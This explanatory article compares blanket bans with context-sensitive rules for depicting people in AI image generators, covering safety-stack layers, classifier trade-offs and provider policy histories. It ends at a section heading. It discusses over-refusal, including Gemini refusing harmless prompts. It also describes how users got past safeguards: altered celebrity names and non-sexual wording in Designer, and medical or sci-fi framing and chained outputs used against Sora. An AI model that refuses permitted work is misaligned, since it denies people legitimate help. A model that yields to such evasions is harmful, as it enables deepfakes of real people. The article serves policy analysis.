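# Blanket restrictions on depicting people in image generation models

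## How image generators restrict pictures of people

An image generator is a program that turns a written request (a prompt) into a picture. The most widely used ones run on their makers' servers. The public reaches them through chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, or through other companies' software, which sends requests through an API. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the output of its own products at four billion images a week. Because every request passes through the provider's servers, the provider can decline any of them. Providers decline some requests because of what the picture would show, such as nudity or gore, and others because of who would be in it.

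A blanket restriction prohibits generating images of a whole class of people, such as children, public figures or all human beings, regardless of what else the image shows or what it is for. Under a context-sensitive rule, the decision depends on what the image shows, whom it could harm and what it appears to be for.

### Drawing from words and editing a photo

Image generators can create a picture from a text prompt alone or modify an existing picture. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, calls these operations "Generations" and "Edits". Google's *Nano Banana image generation* makes the same distinction for its own models. In one of its examples, a developer uploads five images and asks for an office group photo of "these people" making funny faces.

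When a model has only a text prompt to work from, who can become a target depends on its training data. Training collections contain many captioned photographs of presidents and film stars, so a famous name in a prompt may be enough to produce the face. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that its model could in many instances depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. A small-town schoolteacher has no such presence in the data, so typing the teacher's name produces a stranger. Adding details such as red hair, glasses and a gap in the front teeth produces a stranger with those features, who would resemble the teacher only by luck.

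An uploaded photo removes that obstacle because it supplies the face, which the model only has to reproduce in the new picture. Models have been getting better at this. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that "is better at preserving the subjects in your reference photos". That helps a parent making a birthday card, but it also helps someone who wants to put a classmate into a humiliating scene. Uploads therefore extend the risk, which with text prompts falls mostly on famous people, to anyone who has been photographed.

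Pictures of invented people can still be abusive. Sexual imagery of children is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even when it is AI-generated and the child does not exist. Generating and editing can also be mixed in one conversation. In OpenAI's chat-style interface, the model can choose at each turn whether to create a new image or edit one already in the conversation, so a provider whose rule covers only edits has to track what went into each image.

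### Four questions that sort the rules

Most rules about depicting people depend on one or more of four facts: who appears in the picture (anyone, a minor, or a public figure), whether it is photorealistic (able to pass for a photograph), whether it starts from a real photo, and what it shows.

The simplest blanket restrictions depend only on whether an image shows people, or also on who they are. Google's developer settings are clear examples. Google Cloud's *Class PersonGeneration (1.144.0)* lists three options: the model may generate people of all ages, adults only, or no people. A separate setting covers "prominent people", by which Google means celebrities. The general setting overrides it, so a developer who blocks all people also blocks celebrities. Neither setting depends on what the people are doing, so "adults only" excludes a toddler on a tricycle along with harmful images of children.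 Google Cloud describes its "Celebrity" filter as detecting a photorealistic representation of a celebrity. On that wording, the filter doesn't cover a cartoon of the same person.

Some rules depend on several conditions at once. When OpenAI launched image generation in its GPT-4o model, it barred users from editing uploaded photorealistic images of children. This works as a blanket restriction within editing because it applies regardless of what the finished picture would show, although the same product would draw an invented child from a text prompt.

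Only the fourth question distinguishes a picture of a birthday party from a picture of abuse. It is also the hardest to automate, because it requires interpreting what a scene means, while the others require assigning a category. Assigning a category also takes judgement, since a person or a program has to estimate an age, recognise a celebrity, or tell a photograph from a realistic painting. A rule that takes one line to write can therefore need a fairly complex system to enforce.

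### One request on its way through the safety stack

When a parent uploads a photo and types "my daughter blowing out birthday candles", a series of checks, together called the safety stack, screens the prompt, the upload and the finished image. OpenAI describes its stack in system cards, the safety documents it issues with new models. Together, the GPT-4o addendum and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, cover every point where a rule about people could apply.

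**Training data.** The earliest place to restrict images is the training data, long before the parent types anything. OpenAI filters this data to reduce personal information and to prevent or reduce harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. Filtering changes what the model can draw, but it cannot refuse a request. A developer could in principle impose a blanket restriction by removing every picture of a child. The model would then draw children badly for everyone, including the parent, and the developer could not restore the ability without more training. However, because the restriction is part of the image model itself, it also comes with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's checks.

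**The chat model.** In ChatGPT the parent's message first reaches a chat model, which passes work on to the image tool. OpenAI calls this model a first line of defence, since it can decline to start the image tool. The 2.5 card describes policy checks by a language model at the same stage. If a check has only the words to go on, applying a blanket rule on minors means guessing the daughter's age, since she could be turning six or forty. A rule about content is easier to apply because a birthday cake with candles is harmless. A refusal at this stage looks like an ordinary reply, and it might leave the parent unsure what was unsafe about the request. Google Cloud, whose system has a similar step, notes that the model usually answers in text that it cannot generate unsafe images, whereas a block by a filter returns a code.

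Once the chat model has called the image tool, classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) examine the prompt and the uploaded photo. OpenAI compares every upload with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), using a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. It rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, and bans the account. Another classifier looks for CSAM that nobody has catalogued yet.

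The GPT-4o stack next classified each upload as containing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. OpenAI designed the classifier to return "child" for any picture with both an adult and a child, so the birthday photo counts as a child's photo even if a grandmother fills most of the frame. Under a ban on editing children's photos, that label is enough for the system to refuse the request, whatever the edit.

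A context-sensitive rule also needs a way to weigh the photo and the prompt together, because an everyday snapshot and a short instruction can each look innocent and still result in an abusive edit. The 2.5 card lists a combined analysis of input images and prompts, aimed at malicious edits. In the parent's case, the photo shows a child and a cake and the prompt asks for candles, so a context-sensitive rule should allow the edit.

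Generators do not always draw what the prompt describes, and people who want forbidden pictures learn to describe them indirectly. OpenAI therefore runs a last check on the finished image before the user sees it, with a model trained to reason about its content policies from images as well as text. Blanket rules can also apply to finished images. Google Cloud has a "People/Face" code that applies only at this stage, when a face appears although the settings allow none, and its "Child" filter has separate codes for the prompt and the output. The finished image is the best evidence for applying a content rule, but checking it cannot establish the user's purpose, whether the user is really the parent of a child in the picture, or where the image will go next.

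Providers that judge images by their content still have to judge age. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build a CSAM detector. One trains a model on real abuse material, which in most cases is illegal to possess. The other combines a nudity detector with an age estimator to infer whether an image is CSAM, so an error about age can lead it to misclassify the image. It can also miss abuse images in which the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit.

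OpenAI attaches a record of origin to its images in a standard format called C2PA, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Once a picture has been shared, these measures help people establish that it came from an AI system, but they don't stop anyone from making one.

### Two kinds of mistake

A classifier of this sort typically gives each image a score, and the system blocks the image if the score is above a threshold the provider chooses. For example, a provider might forbid edits to photos of children but allow edits to photos of adults. Suppose 1,000 users each upload one photo, 100 showing a child and 900 showing only adults, and all request innocuous edits. The counts below are invented.

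| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Children's photos flagged, of 100 | 81 | 96 |
| Adults' photos flagged, of 900 | 9 | 144 |
| Recall | 81% | 96% |
| Precision | 90% (81 of 90 flags) | 40% (96 of 240 flags) |
| Allowed requests refused | 1% | 16% |

Recall is the share of the images truly in a class that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that truly belong to the class. Lowering the score at which an image is flagged raises recall from 81% to 96% and cuts the missed children's photos from 19 to 4, but it also flags 135 more adults. This happens because the scores of children and adults overlap. A round-faced woman of 22 may score as more childlike than a tall boy of 16, in which case no threshold classifies both correctly. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while a better classifier, with less overlap,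 can reduce both. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes this trade-off for developers using its now-retired Imagen models: the loosest setting blocked fewer requests but might increase objectionable content.

Precision also depends on how common the class is, which is easy to forget when reading a provider's test results. If the 100 children's photos are mixed with 9,900 adults' photos, the same classifier at the same strict threshold still catches 96 children. But it also wrongly flags 16% of the adults, or 1,584, so precision falls from 40% to about 6%.

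Using several layers of checks catches more violating images but also stops more harmless requests, because any one layer can block a request. Three checks that each wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests, independently of one another, will together stop nearly 6%. The gain in recall is smaller if the layers tend to catch the same images. For this reason, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) counts the violating images caught by either the prompt check or the image check, and separately counts those that only the prompt check catches.

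The last row of the table is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the provider's own policy allows. OpenAI uses this definition in its tests. It complicates comparisons between broad and narrow rules, because refusing to edit the birthday picture counts as an error if the policy allows harmless pictures of children, but not if it forbids all edits of children's photos. A provider could therefore lower its measured over-refusal by forbidding more, without helping the parent. Measuring how much harmless use a blanket restriction prevents requires counting the pictures it blocks by design as well as the ones it blocks by mistake.

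People hold roughly four positions on these rules. Defenders of blanket restrictions would refuse the whole class of pictures, including the harmless ones, so that nobody has to rely on software to identify the harmful ones. Supporters of context-sensitive rules want providers to target real-world harm and allow the rest. Joanne Jang takes this position in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), written while she led model behaviour at OpenAI. Supporters of a consent-based approach would let the person depicted decide, who might give permission beforehand or opt out. Others think generators should block little, and that the law and the platforms should punish people who make or spread abusive images.

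## The case for blocking whole categories of people

Defenders of blanket restrictions first point out that a provider knows very little about a request. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a woman and asks for a picture of her drinking in a crowded bar. The user may be the woman herself, or a former partner who plans to send the picture to her employer on a day she called in sick. The photo and the prompt would be identical in both cases. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit images of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. But an uploaded photo doesn't show whether the person consented, so the rule depends on the user's honesty.

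Mistakes are also hard to undo. Once someone has shared a sexual image, the provider cannot delete the copies on phones and in group chats, even if it bans the account. Even a low error rate would produce many such mistakes. OpenAI reports four billion images a week, so an error in one image per million would mean 4,000 bad images a week.

A simple rule also gives users less to argue with. When a decision depends on what a picture is for, a user can invent an acceptable purpose. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that red teamers (outside testers who try to break a system's safeguards) produced more than 15,000 generations before the launch of Sora, a video generator that could animate an uploaded photo. They found that medical or science-fiction settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further protections. They also used the most worrying result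 of one attempt as the starting image for the next, which led to material that no single prompt would produce. If the provider refuses every upload that shows a person, neither tactic works as long as the software detects the person.

The last reason is that the worst of the harm falls on people who aren't the provider's customers, while most of the convenience goes to those who are. A user has accepted the provider's terms and can stop using the product, but the classmate in the uploaded photo has accepted nothing and may never have heard of it. A child could not legally consent even if asked. Defenders therefore argue that a provider is weighing its customers' convenience against other people's safety, not only against the customers' own.

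### Google switches off people

The broadest restriction that a major provider has imposed had a different motive. Google let its Gemini app generate images of people in early February 2024, then turned the feature off about three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, for instance when a user asked for football players, but had failed to account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google turned the feature back on.

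Google's pause shows why a company might rush to adopt a blanket rule. Google could not quickly tell which prompts would go wrong, and every embarrassing picture had people in it. The episode is weak evidence for the argument about consent and irreversible harm, because abuse was not the stated reason for the pause. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, supported the pause but felt a "little conflicted" about how Google had arrived at it, according to an Associated Press report that Quartz carried.

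Google restored the generation of people in stages. In August 2024, its *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying subscribers and business customers, starting in English. Google replaced the ban on depicting anyone with narrower bans on minors and on photorealistic, identifiable individuals, and it also excluded excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported in October that free users still could not generate people, more than seven months after the suspension began.

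Google lets businesses that build on its developer tools make part of the choice through the person-generation setting. The default has varied. For the now-retired Imagen models, Google Cloud set the default to all ages on the Imagen 4 generation models and to adults only on most of the others. In the newer configuration, which Google last updated in April 2026, the model determines whether to draw people if the developer doesn't specify a setting.

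Customers who chose a permissive setting could still be blocked, because Google also kept an allowlist, a list of customers approved to use a feature. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* says that depictions of children may be blocked because of either the customer's settings or the allowlist. In a forum thread titled *Imagen 3*, a developer reported that requests for images of adults had worked for three weeks, then began to fail with a message that images containing people were available only to approved customers. The developer accepted the need to protect minors but thought that a generator that could not draw adults was useless for general purposes.

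Restrictions can also vary by region, at least for video. In July 2026, a developer using Google's Veo video generator cited documentation that allowed only the "adults only" setting in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. The developer complained in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* that Google's system rejected that setting too.

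### Famous people and the limits of a name filter

When users could only type prompts, public figures were the obvious group to block, because a model could draw their faces from their names. Throughout its DALL·E series, OpenAI used technical measures intended to prevent any image of a public figure. According to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, DALL·E 3 refused to draw public figures named in the prompt. The refusal covered a portrait for a school history poster as well as a fake arrest photo. OpenAI dropped this approach for adult public figures in March 2025.

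A filter on names can fail, as it did in Designer, Microsoft's consumer image generator. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. The news site 404 Media linked them to a Telegram group whose members recommended Designer to one another. 404 Media found that Designer refused Swift's name but accepted a slightly altered form of it, and that users got past the filter on sexual content by describing a scene without sexual words. Microsoft then changed Designer to block these workarounds.

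In that case, the rule about who was in the picture and the rule about what it showed both failed. A defender of class-wide blocking could say that the provider should have looked for a face rather than a name. Google's celebrity filter for Imagen did this by checking the finished image as well as the prompt. But a rule that relies on recognising faces is no longer simple to apply, because the provider needs a list of who counts as famous and software that can match a generated face to that list.

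### Photos of everyone else

A list of blocked names would not protect the woman in the bar picture, because the danger to her comes from someone uploading her photo. OpenAI has repeatedly handled this risk by refusing photos of people when it launched a product and accepting them later. Its early DALL·E service did not let users edit images with human faces, for fear of misuse. The Verge reported in *OpenAI’s image generator DALL-E can now edit human faces* that OpenAI lifted the ban in September 2022, after improving its filters.

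When Sora launched in December 2024, OpenAI again restricted uploads that showed faces. In the forum thread *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, a paying customer quoted a notice that the account could not yet make videos from uploaded media containing people. The customer recognised the restriction as a measure against deepfakes but thought it was so broad that it made Sora nearly useless.

The most complete set of restrictions came with the next version, Sora 2, on September 30, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company restricted uploads of images featuring a photorealistic person and did not accept video uploads. It did not support making videos of public figures from text, and it blocked videos of real people generally, except for users who had opted in through a feature that let them control their own likeness. OpenAI explained that some deceptive content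 depends so heavily on context that classifiers cannot easily detect it, which is close to the defenders' argument about hidden intent.

That restriction lasted less than six months. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced that users could make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to those made through the opt-in feature. An attestation gives the company clear grounds for punishing users who lie, but no way to identify them. OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026, which left little time to see how well the new rule worked.

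### Why OpenAI treated a child's photo differently from a child in a prompt

OpenAI's March 2025 ban on editing photorealistic images of children did not cover text prompts. A user could type "a girl flying a kite on a beach" and get a photorealistic image, subject to the same content rules as any other. Sora had already worked similarly. OpenAI rejected uploads that showed anyone under 18 but allowed text prompts about minors, with stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content.

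OpenAI did not explain why it treated photos of children differently from text prompts, but its other rules suggest a reason. A photo generally shows a real child, while a text prompt normally produces a child who does not exist. Famous children are an exception because the model may be able to reproduce their faces from a text prompt, and OpenAI sought to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. Sora's guidelines likewise prohibited depicting real minors, while OpenAI accepted cartoons and sketches of children as long as they were not sexual. On this reading, the company was protecting real children from having any picture made from their photos, and it relied on content rules to prevent abusive pictures of invented children.

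American law gives a further reason for caution about children. It prohibits creating or possessing CSAM, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) points out that this makes it illegal to red-team a model with such material, even simulated material. A developer can ask testers to attempt thousands of violent edits and count how many succeed, but it cannot do the same with sexual edits of children's photos. A ban on uploading children's photos is much easier to test, because the developer needs only ordinary photos of children and adults to see whether the software tells them apart. However, the testing problem cannot fully explain why OpenAI blocked these uploads but allowed text prompts about children, since it applies equally to sexual images of invented children.

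Adobe, which makes the Firefly image generators, seems to have gone as far as OpenAI on uploads. In *What User Guidelines Have I Violated?*, FlexAce (2025) asked on Adobe's support forum why one of its tools had refused to animate a balloon in a picture. "Caroline", replying on the company's behalf, said that users could not edit images of children "under any circumstances". This is a clear example of a blanket restriction, since Caroline could see that the prompt was completely innocent and still made no exception.

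OpenAI's published rules now focus on content. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit CSAM, any other sexualisation of people under 18, and shaming minors for their bodies, among other things. They contain no general ban on depicting minors. In the system card for its newest image model, OpenAI mentions several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors. Neither document repeats the 2025 ban on editing children's photos or states that it has ended, so a parent cannot tell from them whether the birthday photo from the previous section would be accepted.

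### Which reasons justify a ban on a whole class

Not every reason for blocking supports a ban on drawing people altogether. An invented man reading a newspaper has no consent to give or reputation to lose, so the arguments about permission and harm to outsiders do not apply to him. Images of invented people can still deceive, as when someone passes off a generated protest as a real one, but a generated picture of a burning, empty building could mislead the public just as well. The danger comes from photorealism and a false caption, and a ban on people would be an odd way to address it.

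Sexual images are the gravest harm that defenders mention, but on their own they justify banning only sexual images. A provider that refuses to undress anyone doesn't need to know who consented. The inability to verify consent matters much more for pictures that look harmless, such as the one of the woman in the bar. No analysis of that image could show that she will lose a job because of it. A provider that wants to prevent such pictures in advance, and cannot confirm who is asking, has to refuse all realistic edits of real people's photos. This is the strongest argument for a class-wide rule, but it applies only to uploads and recognisable public figures, not to the invented people whom Google's suspension also removed.

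The permanence of the harm is a reason to accept more mistaken refusals, and a little arithmetic shows how many. Let *p* be the share of requests in a class that would end in an abusive image despite every content filter. Let *H* be the harm from one such image and *B* the benefit from one harmless image. If the ban worked perfectly, it would do more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

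In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, which used prompts that people had designed to cause trouble, the safety system blocked 98.4% of unsafe results involving adult nudity or sexual content that used a person's likeness, so 1.6% got through. Suppose, for illustration, that one upload request in a thousand is a comparable attempt. Then *p* is 0.001 × 0.016, or 16 in a million, and the ban is worthwhile if one abusive image is more than about 62,500 times as bad as one harmless image is good. Many people would accept that ratio for a sexual image of a real person weighed against a novelty birthday card, but far fewer would accept it for an unflattering picture of a politician.

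Defenders could fairly object that 1.6% understates the risk from a determined abuser, who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of success, fifty attempts would succeed at least once about 55% of the time. In practice, a provider may block the account long before then, and repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent. A blanket ban is also imperfect, because software sometimes fails to notice the child or the celebrity. The ban should get credit only for the abusive images that it would stop and the content filters would miss. If a stricter content filter could stop most of the same images, the case for refusing the whole category is weaker.

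Of the reasons for blanket restrictions, predictability has fared worst in practice. FlexAce's error message referred only to "User Guidelines", and FlexAce asked whether the rule about children was in them. Developers using Google's models have had similar trouble. Pereira, in *Request allowlist access for personGeneration*, asked for permission to depict minors with a Gemini image model for a company that turns a parent's photo of a child into a picture book. The reply directed Pereira to a sales representative or another forum. In *Content policy clarification*, another developer reported using the same model to turn photos of their own children into superhero illustrations, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The two may have been using different Google services, and forum posts are a poor sample. Still, a rule is predictable only if users can find it and the provider applies it the same way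 to everyone, and making a rule class-wide guarantees neither.

### Can a provider police the narrower line?

Defenders of blanket bans argue that no provider can enforce a content rule well enough to replace them. They can still grant that most pictures of children, celebrities and strangers are harmless, and that a perfect content rule would be better than a ban. OpenAI's own findings give their argument some support. Sora's testers showed that stronger filters were necessary to stop people from turning acceptable uploads into sexual, violent or deceptive videos. OpenAI concedes that classifiers miss some deception because it depends on context, and the law prevents a full test of the safeguards for children. On this view, a provider cannot check that it is allowing only acceptable edits.

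The reply is persuasive for edits of private people's photos, and most of all for children's photos, where a single failure is very serious and direct testing is illegal. It is less persuasive for images of children generated from text. OpenAI had been enforcing a content rule for those images since the launch of Sora, under the same legal limits on testing, so it evidently thought the rule was workable. The difficulty of detecting deception also doesn't settle what to do about it. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that trying to prevent every picture that could be harmful in some context was neither "practical nor advisable", and it relied partly on users' reports and human review for the rest.

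OpenAI's record also suggests that a company's ability to enforce narrower rules changes over time. OpenAI dropped its bans on editing faces in 2022, on depicting adult public figures in 2025 and on uploading photos of people to Sora in 2026. It linked the first and last of these changes to better safeguards. However, a company with paying customers may have commercial reasons to declare its filters ready, and the 2026 announcement gave no error rates that would let outsiders judge them. The 2026 rules even allowed photos showing people under 18, which the original Sora had refused, but placed tighter limits on what users could make from them.

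## The case for judging each request by its content and purpose

OpenAI dropped its ban on depicting adult public figures on March 25, 2025, when it launched image generation in GPT-4o. Two days later, Joanne Jang explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create. She also argued that they are bad at predicting it, because users keep finding purposes nobody on the staff imagined. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that this point in particular resonated with him.

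Jang thought companies adopt broad bans anyway because the harm the bans do is hard to see. A convincing fake of a politician may make the news, but nobody hears about the teacher who gave up on a history poster after a refusal. She and her colleagues had often caught themselves asking whether anyone really needs better memes when the same memes could hurt people. She came to think the question was unfair because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case. In terms of the previous section's inequality, she believed providers set *B*, the benefit of a harmless image, too low.

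This is a good reason to suspect that bans do more harm than they seem to, but it doesn't show how much more. Providers also can't see some of the harm from generated images. At the same launch, OpenAI conceded that users might bully someone with a picture whose meaning only the victim would understand. For example, a picture of a boy eating lunch alone could be cruel, and the company would probably count the request as a success.

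Her last argument was that OpenAI had made progress towards "more precise technical levers", so it no longer had to choose between refusing a whole subject and allowing all of it. The tools have improved since then, and by September 2026 OpenAI was describing the model that checks its images as trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt.

Jang's best-known example is the model's earlier refusal of requests such as "make this person's eyes look moreAsian" and "make this person heavier". She blamed a lack of clear guidelines, and she thought the refusals had unintentionally implied that these features were offensive in themselves. Asking to make a person heavier is harmless when a novelist wants a portrait of a heavy-set detective, but it can be a taunt when the photo shows a classmate. The example is a good argument against refusing every request for an attribute, but it leaves open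 whether software can distinguish harmless requests from taunts.

### What OpenAI allowed, and what it still refused

The new policy let users depict adult public figures, under the same safeguards that OpenAI used for edits to photos of real people. OpenAI still tried to block pictures that broke its rules on violence, hateful imagery, instructions for illicit activities and erotic content. Public figures could opt out of being depicted at all. OpenAI expected the change to help with educational, historical, satirical and political speech. For example, a portrait of a president for a school history poster, which DALL·E 3 had refused, was now acceptable.

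OpenAI treated some kinds of offensive content similarly. It allowed hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral setting if the picture did not clearly praise an extremist agenda. It also generally allowed violence in art and fiction, but tried to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts.

Jang wrote that OpenAI had decided to "play it safe" with minors, and the company banned editing photos of children. It also refused all requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. OpenAI presented both as rules it might revisit as it learned more. Jang's approach therefore allows a broad rule where mistakes would be especially serious, or where the company doesn't yet know how to write a narrower one.

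### One request about four people

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a clothed person and types "put this person in a swimsuit". A ban on editing photos of people would block the request without further inquiry. Under a context-sensitive rule, the answer depends on who the person is and what they agreed to, which the provider can only partly observe.

| Person in the photo | Facts that decide the case | What the provider can observe |
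|---|---|---|
| The user, on holiday | Whether the user really is the person shown, and is an adult | An adult-looking person on a beach |
| A colleague | Whether the colleague agreed | The photo, and anything the user writes about the colleague |
| An actor | Whether the actor agreed, and whether the result is sexual or deceptive | A famous face, and the pose and style of the finished picture |
| Someone who looks sixteen | The person's real age | The person's apparent age |

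The holiday photo and the colleague's photo may be impossible to tell apart. A beach in the background is little evidence, because colleagues post holiday photos too. OpenAI leaves consent to its users and tells them to make sure they have permission to use a person's likeness.

Many users ignored that condition. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, described an investigation by WIRED magazine into people who used Gemini and ChatGPT to alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis, often without the women's consent. In one case, a Reddit user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and someone did. WIRED's own limited tests found that basic prompts in plain English could produce such pictures. OpenAI replied that it had loosened some limits that year on adult bodies in nonsexual situations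 but still prohibited altering another person's likeness without consent. Its software, however, could not determine whether the person pictured had consented.

A provider could respond with a stricter content rule that uses only what is visible, such as refusing any edit that leaves a real person wearing less than in the uploaded photo. This would protect the colleague and the woman in the sari without anyone having to establish consent. It would also block the user's own holiday picture and a swimwear shop's virtual fitting room, but it would still allow birthday cards and office portraits.

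Occasionally a user tells the model that the person pictured has not consented. Reuters reporters testing Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told it that their photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edits. In some cases they added that the people were shy or had been victims of abuse. Meta's Llama model refused one such prompt, replying that it was wrong to make content that could distress a survivor of sexual violence. A chat model can act on this information when a user discloses it, but users who want the picture will soon learn to leave it out.

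In the actor's case, the provider can at least recognise the face and judge whether the picture is sexual. According to Enterprise AI World, OpenAI placed particularly strict limits on nudity in pictures of real people. OpenAI also told US senators that it tried to stop erotic and other adult images, so the actor's permission would not have made a sexual picture acceptable. Permission mattered more for an ordinary swimsuit picture. OpenAI required explicit consent for editing a photo of any real person, but it let users generate pictures of public figures by typing their names, unless those people had opted out. A user without the actor's consent could therefore break the rules by uploading the actor's photo, but perhaps comply with them by typing the actor's name.

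When the person in an image looks sixteen, age outweighs everything else, and the provider has to decide what to do when it is unsure. OpenAI tuned its 2025 classifier to label borderline cases as children, which meant refusing the edit. A nineteen-year-old woman who looks younger would be refused a harmless edit of her own picture. Similarly, OpenAI planned for ChatGPT to default to its under-18 version when it was not confident that a user was an adult (Fortune, 2025).

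xAI took the opposite approach. According to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, Grok's safety guidelines prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create CSAM. But they also told Grok to assume good intent and avoid worst-case assumptions when users asked for images of young women. The guidelines added that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. That is literally true, since people of eighteen and nineteen are teenagers, but it resolves the doubt in the user's favour when the possible mistake is a sexual picture of a child. Jang had also warned against reasoning from worst cases. The difference is that she made an exception for minors, and without that exception her principle becomes much harder to defend.

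### Users can lie about their purpose or say nothing

In the bikini cases, a short instruction with no explanation was enough to get the image. Defenders of blanket restrictions worry that users will invent acceptable purposes, but these cases suggest that users often don't need to. A rule that considers purpose therefore needs a default for requests that don't state one.

The best way to deal with users who might lie about their purpose is to give little weight to their stories and judge the harm the picture could do. OpenAI has moved in this direction. In the system card for Images 2.0, it said that it had shifted its evaluations from matching images to a list of forbidden categories towards assessing the real risk of harm. It also trained the model's "thinking mode", which reasons before it draws, to turn a bad request into a safe picture. Someone who claims to need a gory battlefield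 photo for a history lesson might get a battlefield without the gore, which an honest teacher could still use but which would not give a liar the gore they wanted. Before any filtering, thinking mode drew forbidden images less than a third as often as the standard mode on prompts that OpenAI had designed to cause violations.

Judging requests this way works when the harm is visible in the picture. It protects the woman in the bar from the previous section much less, because her picture contains nothing sexual or violent. Small edits are hard to judge for a similar reason. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* reported that slightly altered images of people who had not consented were spreading on X and becoming much harder to spot. For edits like these, a context-sensitive rule has to rely on victims to report the picture after it is made, or fall back on a broader ban.

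### Decisions that are hard to predict or appeal

A user can understand a rule such as "no edits to photos of children" before uploading anything. It is harder to predict how a model will weigh harm against purpose, and small differences between requests may change the answer. SpaceDaily reported that NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks disinformation, asked image generators for photos of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians. Google's Gemini refused to show Epstein with Donald Trump but produced realistic photos of Epstein with other politicians. Google may have had a reason for treating Trump differently, but a user could not have worked it out from the pictures Gemini produced.

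An image generator may not apply its provider's rules as the provider intended. OpenAI allowed pictures in the style of a studio but not in the style of a living artist. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, citing copyright.

Unpredictable decisions are also harder to appeal. A user wrongly blocked by a ban on children's photos only has to show that the person in the photo is an adult, while a user whose picture was classified as harassment has to argue about what the picture means, and perhaps about a private joke that no reviewer can verify. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish bullying from self-deprecating humour.

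Supporters can reply that blanket rules have also been unpredictable, since developers could not find out why Google had blocked their pictures of people. Companies that judge each request can also publish worked examples and tell users which part of a request caused a refusal. Jang's account supports giving clearer guidance, since she traced the refusals about eyes and weight to the absence of clear guidelines. But she also expected OpenAI to keep revising its policies in response to what users did, and said that this was not a failure. Frequent revision may improve the rules, but it makes older examples a poor guide to current decisions.

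### Commercial pressure in both directions

Jang anticipated that people would accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards, and some did suspect motives other than principle. The Decoder noted that xAI's Grok 3 had almost no image restrictions and that AI companies faced US political pressure to be "less woke". The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) warned that a more powerful and less censored generator would worsen fears about deepfakes. It also noted the claim that a million people had signed up to ChatGPT within an hour of the release.

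Other companies also have commercial reasons to be permissive. Meta owns Instagram, and users might stay on its services for pictures of people they know. Michelle (2026) reported in *Your Public Instagram Photos Can Now Be Used For AI Consumption* that Meta let users create AI images by mentioning a public Instagram account in the prompt. With such a feature, a user may not need to upload a photo to depict someone who isn't famous.

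In October 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, repeated tests they had run on six image generators that spring. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, concluded that only one company had made real safety improvements. Critics who suspect that competition weakens safeguards can cite this result, but technical difficulty or a sincere belief in Jang's argument could also explain it.

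Commercial interests can also favour restriction. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to allow erotica for verified adults by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", which is close to Jang's point about who should decide. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported the following March that OpenAI had abandoned the plan amid concerns from investors and staff about safety measures. A company may refuse more than its principles require because it fears lawsuits and bad publicity, or less because it wants more users.

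OpenAI also retreated on one of the uses it had cited in favour of the 2025 policy. Its Sora app let users make videos of historical figures, and some users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. swearing or behaving in other ways that his estate found disrespectful. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), OpenAI responded by pausing all depictions of King. A content rule could have blocked the insulting videos and still allowed a classroom video about the civil rights movement. The company acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness.

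## The case for letting the person depicted decide

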